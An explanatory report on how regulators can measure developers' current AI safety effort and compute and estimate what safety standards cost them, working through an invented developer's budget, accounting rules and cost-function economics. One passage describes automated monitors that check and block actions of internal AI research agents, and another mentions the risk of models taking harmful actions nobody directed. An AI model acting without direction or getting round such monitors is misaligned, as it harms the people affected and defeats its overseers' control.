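# How much safety effort and compute AI developers supply, and how regulators can estimate what safety standards cost them

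## What a regulator needs to know about the cost of safety

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They also devote staff time, computing power ("compute") and money to making these models less likely to harm people. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests, protect the model files from theft and monitor how people use the released models. Developers still largely decide for themselves how much of this to do. A government that wants more of it can set a safety standard, which is a binding requirement on a developer's conduct, its safeguards or the risk its models may pose.

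A regulator has to estimate what a standard will cost developers before anyone has spent the money. An estimate that is far too low leads to a rule that firms evade or cannot meet. The industry has reason to push estimates up, and one that is far too high can stop a worthwhile rule from being adopted.

### The developer and the regulator

A developer rents chips, hires staff and acquires data, and uses them to produce both capability and safety. Chips are the largest expense. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $9.7bn in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, attributes $4.1bn of that to research compute (the chips used for experiments, training and internal model runs) and $2.7bn to inference (running a trained model). Research compute was an even larger share of spending at two smaller Chinese developers, at $142m of $314m for MiniMax over nine months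 and $183m of $312m for Z.ai over six. The Chinese figures come from stock-market listing documents, while the Anthropic figures rest on press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433m in 2023.

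Much of the information a regulator would need is not public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest models. Total compute is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026) estimates Google DeepMind's compute at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and other uses.

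Company accounts are of limited help in estimating the cost of safety. OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a journalist's reporting, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Anthropic published far more in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a share sale. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that at least $5.93bn of the $8.95bn compute bill for the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. Neither the Tom's Hardware breakdown nor Epoch's lists safety separately.

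### What counts as safety effort

Safety effort is the staff, compute and outside services that a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the risk of harm from a model. For example, a developer needs staff to design a test for dangerous abilities and compute to run it.

Outside services include independent evaluators, hired attackers who probe a model for weaknesses, and purchased data. These services cost more than their invoices show. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it drew on non-public evidence and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic staff had to prepare those answers, and their time is counted in the staff budget.

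The cost of delaying a model is the profit that the developer loses or postpones. No invoice records this cost, so a regulator who adds up only purchases will count it as zero. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

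### An invented developer

No real developer's accounts are complete enough to calculate with, so the arithmetic from here on uses an invented developer whose figures are all made up.

| Per year | Total | Share for safety | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20bn | | |
| Research compute | $6bn | 6% | $360m |
| Research staff | $2bn | 10% | $200m |
| Customer inference | $4bn | | |
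| All safety effort | | | $560m |

The $560m equals 2.8% of revenue. It covers only staff and research compute, so outside services, delay and any safeguards that run while the model serves customers would add to the cost.

The example developer is a plausible size, though already a little small. Anthropic took in $16.29bn of revenue in the first half of 2026 and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, used about as much research compute in those six months as the example developer uses in a year. The example developer's ratio of research compute to customer inference is 1.5, which matches Epoch's figures for Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic's ratio had risen to about 2.5 by the first half of 2026.

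### The cost function

Economists describe a firm like this with a cost function, which gives the least cost of producing a stated output at stated input prices. For a developer that produces both capability and safety it reads:

C(q, s; w, r, t) = the smallest wL + rK that yields q and s under technology t

Here q is capability, s is safety, w is the wage, r is the price of compute, L is staff hours and K is chip-hours. Outside services are mostly other people's working hours, so a regulator can price them roughly as staff. Delay has no purchase price, so the regulator has to add it to C separately.

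Safety is harder to measure than capability, which has test scores, because safety has no agreed unit. Spending is a poor substitute because C is the *least* cost of reaching s, and a wasteful firm can spend a great deal without reaching it. If two developers get similar results on the same safety tests but one spends three times as much, the difference is probably due to waste or bookkeeping, and the regulator should not treat the larger figure as the cost of safety.

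The price of compute, r, also varies. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5bn of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). For a developer that is short of chips, moving a chip-hour to safety costs what the best alternative use would have earned. This cost, called the shadow price, can be higher than any rent the developer pays.

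Technology, t, shifts the whole function, and it has recently improved fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research. They scored about 20% in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. If AI systems can take over part of safety research, last year's estimate of C is too high.

The rate at which a firm's cost rises with an input's price equals the quantity of that input it uses: ∂C/∂r = K. This is Shephard's lemma, as given in ISEG's university lecture slides, and the report uses it again later. For the example developer, a 1% rise in the price of compute adds about $60m to the research bill, $3.6m of it for safety. This holds only for small price changes. After a large rise, the developer will use fewer chips and more people where it can, so the bill grows by less than the lemma implies.

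How far developers can replace staff with compute is an open question, but one demonstration hints that the scope in safety research is wide. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, reports that nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for 800 cumulative hours, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This was Anthropic's own test, on one problem, so it supports the possibility of replacing staff with compute but provides little evidence of the rate of substitution across a whole safety programme.

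That swap depends only on the relative price of inputs. If wages and chip prices both double, total cost doubles and the mix of inputs stays the same, as the History of Economic Thought Website's *The Cost Function* derives geometrically. A regulator can run two simple checks on any cost function that a consultant or developer provides. The first is to double both prices and see whether cost doubles. The second is to compare the slope in r with the chip-hours the developer logged. A function that fails either check contains a mistake or describes a firm that is not minimising its costs.

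### Marginal cost and the supply of safety

A regulator rarely needs to know the whole cost function C. A standard requires more safety, so the regulator needs the marginal cost, ∂C/∂s, which is the cost of one more unit of safety with capability q held fixed. If safety training uses chips that would otherwise have gone to capability, the developer must rent more chips to keep q the same, and that rent is part of the cost of safety. If the training also makes the model more useful, the marginal cost is lower than what the developer spends on the training.

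The marginal cost of safety usually rises. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, borrows a formula from research on how models improve with more data. The cost of accidents falls in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the effective number of data points in safety training and β measures how easily the model learns. Each data point costs the same, but halving the cost of accidents requires doubling the data if β is 1 and quadrupling it if β is ½. Tsoy intends the formula for everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not for catastrophic risks, for which it is at best an analogy.

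The formula can show where a firm stops spending on safety. Suppose that β = 1 and that the example developer's $560m leaves $2,240m a year of expected harm, so that spending times remaining harm always equals 560 × 2,240 = 1,254,400 (in millions of dollars, squared). Suppose also that the firm itself bears a quarter of any harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputation. At $560m of spending, one more dollar removes $4 of expected harm, so removing a dollar of harm costs 25 cents, which is also what the firm gains from removing it. Beyond that point, each further dollar of harm costs more to remove than the firm gets back, so a profit-seeking firm stops at $560m.

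How much the firm spends depends on its share of the harm. If it bears a share θ, it minimises the sum of its spending, x, and its part of the harm, θ × 1,254,400/x. The best x for the firm is then the square root of θ × 1,254,400.

| Firm's gain from averting $1 of harm | Safety spending | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $560m | $2,240m |
| $0.50 | $792m | $1,584m |
| $1.00 | $1,120m | $1,120m |

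This table shows the firm's supply of safety. The firm's marginal cost determines how much safety it supplies at each level of private gain, and its actual private gain determines which row applies. A regulator who knows only that the firm spends $560m knows one row, and cannot tell from it whether safety is expensive for the firm or brings it little profit.

### External harm

External harm is harm that falls on other people and that the developer does not pay for. In the example, it is three quarters of the total harm. A society that counts all the harm would choose the bottom row, with $1,120m of spending. Spending and expected harm would then total $2,240m a year, compared with $2,800m under the firm's own choice. The firm supplies half as much effort as society would choose, even though it makes no mistake and breaks no rule.

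The gap also depends on β. If β is ½ and the $560m and the quarter share stay the same, the socially best spending is about $1.4bn.

Developers do not dispute that the harm could reach well beyond their customers. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developed irresponsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk factor in the prospectus concerns models that take harmful actions nobody directed. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it would bear only a small share of the harm from the worst of these outcomes. The gap between the firm's gain from preventing a disaster and society's gain is therefore widest for the largest disasters.

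Tsoy finds that investment in safety can fall short even for ordinary accidents. In Tsoy's analysis, one developer sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when it misbehaves. A safer model saves these firms money, but the developer recovers only part of the saving through the fee it negotiates, so it may invest too little in safety. Competition generally pushes the firms, however, to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Competition therefore does not always erode safety, and a regulator should ask where in the supply chain the shortfall arises.

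Some developers also claim to want more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty adds to the company's private gain from safety, though probably not enough to close the gap. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as a promise to accept embedded outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. Such a company may sincerely value safety and still supply less of it than it would like every developer to supply.

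### Four uses of a cost estimate

A regulator wants a cost estimate for four decisions, and each needs a slightly different number.

A standard is worth its cost if the harm it averts exceeds the extra spending it requires. Raising the example developer's safety spending from $560m to $1,120m costs an extra $560m and averts $1,120m of expected harm, so the standard is worth it. Counting the full $1,120m as the cost would make the cost and benefit look equal. Regulators can spot this fairly common mistake when the projected cost exceeds any spending increase the developer's budgets could accommodate.

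Whether firms can meet the standard depends on their finances. The extra $560m is 2.8% of the example developer's revenue, but it could be a much larger share of its profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974m in one quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567m in the next, while holding about $132bn in cash and short-term investments, so one quarter's profit would have been a bad guide to what it could afford. Still, in Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules raise safety, but strict ones cut profits enough that the developer might leave the market.

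The burden also falls unevenly across developers. Suppose a standard requires every developer to spend $50m on testing. That is 0.25% of the example developer's revenue, but nearly all of the $53m that MiniMax earned over the nine months in Epoch's figures. An industry average would hide this difference, so the regulator needs to know the costs for each firm.

Finally, a regulator needs the cost estimate to decide how large a penalty must be, because a developer that ignores the standard saves whatever compliance would have cost. The relevant figure is the developer's own saving, which includes the profit from not delaying a release and may be far more than the cost to society.

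The regulator first measures how much safety effort developers supply now, models how they choose that amount, and looks at what has changed it so far. It then works out the cost of a standard item by item, estimates a cost function from data, and tests whether that function is stable and whether the developers' figures are true. The regulator can set the standard, and the penalties and inspections to enforce it, only after these steps.

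## Measuring the safety effort and compute developers supply now

Any error in measuring current safety spending causes an equally large error in the estimated added cost of a standard. Suppose a standard would require the example developer to spend $800m a year on safety, $240m more than its current $560m. A regulator who overlooked $100m of the current spending would estimate the added cost at $340m, over 40% too high.

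To build this baseline, the regulator first decides what counts as safety and picks a unit and a denominator, then gathers figures and checks them against each other. The few available figures are based on different definitions, so a regulator who starts with them will probably compare numbers that measure different things.

### What counts as safety

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its research compute went to safety. It counted work such as alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Because the estimate covered only research compute, it left out safeguards that run while a model serves customers.

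Training that makes a model both safer and more useful is the hardest work to classify. For instance, training a model to follow instructions closely improves the product and also makes the model less likely to do something nobody asked for. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, count an activity as risk reduction only if its sole purpose is to protect society and it does not also improve capabilities. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data and testing for national security risks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish how they use their compute, and similarly class any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work.

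Strict rules like these suit a law that limits capability research, because developers would have reason to present such research as safety work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that their own strict rule will cover some harmless work, because they think this is better than letting real capability research escape the limit. But a strict rule makes a cost baseline too low. If a standard requires training that a developer already does for commercial reasons, the standard adds nothing to the developer's costs, however the accounts label that training.

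The regulator can keep a narrow total, which counts only pure risk reduction, and a broad one, which also counts mixed work. Suppose that $240m of the example developer's $360m of safety compute is pure risk reduction and $120m is mixed, and that the capabilities budget includes another $300m of mixed training. Safety then accounts for 4% of research compute on the narrow total and 11% on the broad one. Adding the $200m of safety staff brings the baseline to $440m or $860m. A regulator who based the $800m requirement on the broad total but measured the baseline with the narrow one would predict a cost of $360m for a standard that the developer already meets.

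Security spending is also hard to classify, because a developer protects its model files partly to stop criminals and hostile governments from misusing them and partly because the files are valuable to competitors. It would buy much of this protection even if it did not care about the public. Security should have its own line in the baseline, so that the regulator can include it when costing a security standard and leave it out when comparing developers that classify it differently.

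Developers also monitor the AI agents they use internally. Mint reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to staff. Counting safety staff would miss most of this effort because machines do nearly all of it.

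Monitoring lowers the risk of harm, so it belongs in the baseline. But its cost grows with the number of agents, so a developer that automates more of its research will seem to invest more in safety even if it monitors each agent no more closely. The regulator can avoid this by recording monitoring as an overhead, meaning the compute spent on monitoring as a percentage of the compute used by the agents being monitored. If the example developer's agents used $500m of research compute and monitoring added 4%, the monitoring would cost $20m. Twice as many agents would double the cost and leave the overhead at 4%.

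### Rules for counting compute

Once the regulator has a definition, it needs rules for what to count in each total. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles. They had in mind laws that apply once the cost or compute behind a model passes a threshold, but most of the principles also work for a safety baseline.

Casper and colleagues' main rule is to count everything a project used, including data preparation, failed attempts and models trained only to teach other models. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6m. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model used to train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches of development. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of their work into whatever the rules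 exempt.

Counting only final training runs would miss most of the compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs that produced released models took only 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares at MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but final runs would remain a minority of spending even if the estimates were off by a factor of two. Similarly, a safety baseline that covers only the tests on the released model misses all the safety work on versions that the developer abandoned.

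Casper and colleagues make two exemptions. A developer need not count the cost of open resources that it gets free from others, such as a public dataset, though regulators may want to count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so. The developer may also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so that the law does not discourage such work. To measure a safety baseline, the regulator has to reverse this second exemption, because the exempt work is what it wants to measure. The regulator should also keep that work in the denominator when it calculates the share of research compute spent on safety. If the example developer's $360m were subtracted from research compute first, the share would be 6.4% instead of 6%.

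The remaining principles let developers estimate what they cannot measure, but require them to file an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. Regulators could use these reports even where no threshold applies, because the list of exempt risk-reduction work would amount to a narrow safety baseline. Casper and colleagues also want the rules updated regularly, perhaps every three or six months, and separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer can cut its costs but use more compute by replacing human-written data with machine-generated data. A regulator who tracked only cost or only compute would record a fall or a rise when the developer had only changed its method.

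Their accounting leaves out human labour, however, which is a serious gap for safety because staff make up a larger share of safety spending than of research spending overall. The example developer spends 75% of its research budget on compute, but only 64% of its safety budget. Safety therefore gets 6% of research compute but 7% of research compute and staff combined ($560m of $8bn). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI research spending. A regulator could calculate that share separately for safety to see how far a compute-only figure understates the effort.

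### Choosing a unit

Dollars are the natural unit for costing a standard because staff, compute and outside services can be added into one total. But the price of compute changes, so a developer's safety spending can rise without any increase in safety work. Chip-hours avoid this problem, but chips differ in speed. Epoch converts between chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second, and by this measure one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equals about 0.66 of an Nvidia H100. A developer that gave its safety teams the slower chips and reported raw chip-hours would overstate those teams' share of its compute.

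Researchers can also count operations, the individual calculations that the chips perform. To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 11.2 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22m. But Denain and Wu allow utilisation in ordinary training to range from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3.00, so the same run could cost from $12m to $56m. Regulators who estimate cost from operations should therefore give a range, and those with access to the developer's bills should use the bills instead.

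Counting operations is also likely to understate safety's share. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large training runs, because chips sit idle between runs and while researchers fix failed jobs. Suppose safety work takes 6% of chip-hours at 15% utilisation and everything else runs at 30%. Safety then accounts for 3.1% of operations, although the developer pays for 6% of the hours. Chip-hours are therefore the better measure for estimating cost.

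### Choosing a denominator

The example developer's $360m of safety compute can look small or large depending on what the regulator divides it by.

| Denominator | Size | $360m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $10bn | 3.6% |
| Research compute | $6bn | 6% |
| One final training run, at 10% of research compute | $0.6bn | 60% |

The 60% is misleading because it compares a whole year's safety programme with a single run. If only $30m of the safety compute went into that run, the proper share would be 5%. A similar mismatch may explain any safety share that seems implausibly high, so the regulator should check that the numerator and denominator cover the same work over the same period.

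A developer's total compute is a poor denominator for tracking its safety effort over time, because the total grows whenever customers use its models more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after putting a higher share into research in 2024. If OpenAI had used 6% of its research compute for safety in both years, safety's share of total compute would have fallen to about 3% in 2025 because of customer use, without any change in its safety work.

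It is also unclear what "all compute" should include. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, but OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the choice of whether to count this compute affects a developer's total by around 10% to 25%. Adding 25% to the total would lower the example developer's share of all compute from 3.6% to 2.9%.

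Research compute is the better denominator for comparing how developers divide their research effort, but it leaves out safeguards that run in the service customers use. Dean and Larsen invent a disclosure in which 4% of all compute goes to classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse and another 4% goes to research with little effect on capabilities. A share of research compute would leave out the classifiers, which are half of this effort. Another 7% of the compute is idle, and the regulator has to decide whether to count it. Idle chips cost money, so a cost estimate should include them and divide their cost among the other uses in proportion to compute, unless the developer reserves the chips for one purpose.

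The share of a developer's resources that goes to safety is hard to interpret without knowing the total. Epoch estimated, in H100-equivalents, how much compute five frontier developers used for research and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25m to 2.19m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01m to 2.55m |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84m to 1.72m |
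| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61m to 1.64m |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55m to 0.70m |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI compute at around 20 million in May 2026, so other organizations used most of it. The intervals are so wide that a regulator cannot tell from outside whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. If DeepMind used a given percentage of its compute for safety, that could be twice as many chips at the top of its range as at the bottom.

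### The available figures

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. If that share had held throughout the first half of the year, safety would have accounted for about $356m of the $5.93bn research bill that Tom's Hardware calculated. That is nearly as much as the example developer spends on safety compute in a year.

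A single week is weak evidence for that sum. The example developer uses about $115m of research compute a week, of which $6.9m goes to safety. An extra $5m of tests before a release would raise safety's share that week from 6% to about 10%. Anthropic also chose the week and classified the work itself. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, and that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

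Press accounts disagree about what a further figure, 12%, measures. Mint and Infobae describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

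Mint's and EconoTimes' accounts of the 12% figure could both be true. If 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, as Mint reports, that research can have used at most half of all research compute, since otherwise its safety projects alone would exceed the 6% total. EconoTimes' figure of 12% for the size of AI-driven research is well within that limit. Most accounts support Mint's reading, but news outlets often rely on each other, so how many agree is weak evidence. A regulator should use the 6% and ask Anthropic for the chip-hours behind the 12%. If Mint is right, AI-driven research devoted about twice as large a share of its compute to safety as Anthropic's research overall, and the company's safety share might rise as it automates more.

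Staff counts cover more developers but are less accurate. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, according to a March 2026 column in Mint. It counted broadly, including people with general technical titles, fellows on temporary contracts and people who had reported flaws for a reward.

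OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". This is plausible, because an engineer who spends a third of her time on safeguards may not mention them on LinkedIn. But outsiders have to rely on the rough count, because the companies refuse to release the records that could correct it.

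The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including sales and administration, so it is not comparable with the 10% of research staff costs in the example. If researchers made up half of the workforce and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety's share of research staff would be about 6.8%. A regulator with access to payroll could measure working time instead of relying on job titles, which would also count the third of the engineer's time spent on safety.

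A third approach counts publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Its author used a language model to classify each title as safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company. The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

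This is the weakest of the three measures. It counts a short blog post as much as a year-long project, and the author acknowledges that a post on a company's website is not equivalent to a paper in DeepMind's index. Anthropic's decline could mean only that its product teams have begun to publish more. The sample also seems to have missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. More fundamentally, developers don't publish most of their research on improving language models, but they have less reason to withhold safety findings. Counting publications therefore probably overstates safety's share of the work, and a change in the trend may reflect a change in how much developers keep secret.

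### Pledges

A promise of future compute does not belong in the baseline for current supply. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team and promised to use 20% of its computing power on safety research. Within a year it had dissolved the team, and both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. This does not prove that OpenAI withheld the compute, since it could have moved the work to other teams. But a regulator who had entered 20% as current supply would have had no chip-hour data to support that figure, and within a year could no longer have asked the team for it.

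The amount of compute pledged also depends on the date when the developer's total is measured. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 fleet is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the 2025 fleet, while a fifth of the 2025 fleet is about 349,000. A developer could keep a promise of the smaller amount while safety's share of its compute fell by more than nine tenths. A useful pledge would specify the fleet, the date and the kinds of work included. The regulator would still count only the chip-hours that safety teams had used. Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports of this kind, checked by outside auditors, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

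### Checking the baseline

Epoch's work on total compute shows how to test one estimate against another. Epoch estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from the electrical power the company disclosed, and separately from its reported spending on cloud computing. The two results were close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. Epoch relies on the power figures, partly because estimating the fleet on a given day from a year's spending requires more assumptions.

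Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about 75% as much power capacity at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, or the two figures may follow different accounting rules. OpenAI also had an interest in how its rival looked, since the estimate came from a memo to investors. A regulator who finds a gap like this in a developer's safety accounts should ask for monthly figures before suspecting dishonesty, because growth within the year is the simplest explanation.

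Growth this fast also makes it unreliable to estimate an annual total from a single week. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, multiplying the first week of January by 52 gives less than half of the year's total, and multiplying the last week of December by 52 gives nearly twice the total. A week in mid-July gives about the right total.

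The regulator can also compare safety's share of compute with its share of staff costs. In the example budget, the developer spends $1.80 on compute for each dollar of safety staff pay and $3.13 for each dollar of other research staff pay. The lower ratio for safety is expected, since safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs. If a developer reported that safety took 15% of its compute but only 5% of its research staff costs, its safety staff would have over three times as much compute per dollar of pay as other research staff. Automated monitoring might explain some of that difference. Otherwise, the developer has most likely booked mixed training as safety, and the regulator should ask for the largest items on the list.

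## Modelling how a developer chooses its safety effort

A baseline records how much a developer spends on safety, but not why it spends that amount. To predict how the developer will respond to a fine, a cheaper safety technique or a new rival, the regulator needs a model of how the developer decides what to spend.

### The decision rule

As in the earlier example, a profit-seeking developer stops adding safety when another dollar of it brings back only a dollar. Part of the return is a lower expected private loss, meaning the share of the expected harm that the developer itself bears. Safety can also raise revenue, for example if a bank refuses to buy a model without it. The developer chooses the number of units of safety, s, that maximises

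profit = R(s) − D(s) − p × s

where R is revenue, D is expected private loss and p is the price of a unit of safety. At the best s, the extra revenue from one more unit plus the private loss it prevents equals p.

Safety effort can reduce revenue, because a model that refuses too many requests loses customers and tests that delay a release postpone sales. Where chips are scarce, p should reflect their shadow price rather than their rental price.

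### One hazard

Suppose that criminals can use the example developer's model to defraud people. Let one unit of safety be the amount of work that costs $1m at today's prices, and let the developer's expected private loss from this hazard, in millions of dollars a year, be

D(s) = 500 × exp(−s/200)

With no safety work, the loss is $500m. The first $200m of work cuts it to $184m, and the next $200m cuts it to $68m. For now, safety has no effect on revenue.

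The first dollar spent on safety averts $2.50 of private loss. After $100m of spending, one more dollar averts $1.52. The figure falls to one dollar when spending in millions, s, reaches 200 × ln(2.5), or about $183m. The developer therefore stops there, at roughly a third of its $560m safety budget, and accepts the remaining $200m of expected loss, because spending another $100m would avert only $79m of it.

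If the harm to society is ten times as large as the private loss, the right amount to spend is $200m × ln(25), or about $644m. Expected harm to society is then $200m a year, compared with $2bn under the developer's own choice. The extra $461m of spending averts $1.8bn of expected harm.

On the exponential curve, the regulator does not need to know the tenfold figure very precisely. If the harm to society were twenty times the private loss, the right amount of spending would rise by only $139m, to $782m. The figure matters more on the report's earlier curve, where harm falls in proportion to 1/n and the best spending rises with the square root of the harm. If the harm were a hundred times the private loss, the best spending would be six times the developer's own on the exponential curve and ten times on the earlier one. Data on small accidents may fit both curves equally well, so the regulator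 should calculate the answer with each.

### When safety gets cheaper

If a new technique halves the price of each unit of safety, the developer buys units until the last one averts a loss equal to half the old price. This happens at 200 × ln(5), or about 322 units, which cost $161m in total.

| Price of one unit | Units bought | Spending | Private loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 45 | $89m | $400m |
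| $1m | 183 | $183m | $200m |
| $0.5m | 322 | $161m | $100m |
| $0.25m | 461 | $115m | $50m |

A regulator who watched only spending would conclude that safety effort had fallen by 12%, when the developer had bought 76% more safety and halved its expected loss. Spending alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, although the two sometimes move together. When the price of safety falls from $2m to $1m, both rise, because at $2m safety was so expensive that the developer bought little of it.

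A standard that fixes a dollar amount has the same weakness. At the halved price, the best amount for society is 782 units, which cost $391m. A rule that still required $644m would force the developer to waste about $250m a year.

### The Gordon–Loeb result

In the table, the developer never spends more than 37% of the $500m it would lose without any safety work. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) found the same ceiling for companies that protect data from attack, and managers still use it as a rule of thumb.

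In their model, a company's data has a vulnerability v, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. Spending z lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

This is the earlier decision rule without a revenue term. For two families of curves, v/(αz + 1)^β with β of at least 1, and v^(αz+1), Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z is less than 1/e, or about 36.8%, of the expected loss vL. The ceiling is often lower, such as 25% for the first family when β is 1.

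The result holds only if each further dollar buys less protection than the one before, new security has no fixed cost, and the company cares only about expected values. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because few companies would judge those by expected value alone. A company that disliked risk would spend more.

The ceiling also depends on the shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for every curve that meets their general assumptions, and Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not. His counterexamples start from a threat that a company can remove completely if it spends enough. If the developer in the example could remove the whole hazard for $500m, and its remaining expected loss were proportional to the square of its shortfall from that sum, it would spend $250m, half of its initial expected loss.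 Willemson could bring that share close to 100% by relaxing one technical condition on the curve's smoothness.

The ceiling of 37% of expected losses limits what a company should spend to protect itself, but an AI standard also protects other people. A $644m standard is 129% of the developer's own expected loss, but only 13% of the $5bn of harm that society would otherwise expect. A developer could still cite the ceiling to object to the standard, and it may well come up in arguments about AI standards. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that University of Maryland researchers have applied the model to AI-driven cyberattacks and recommend generally capping budgets at that level.

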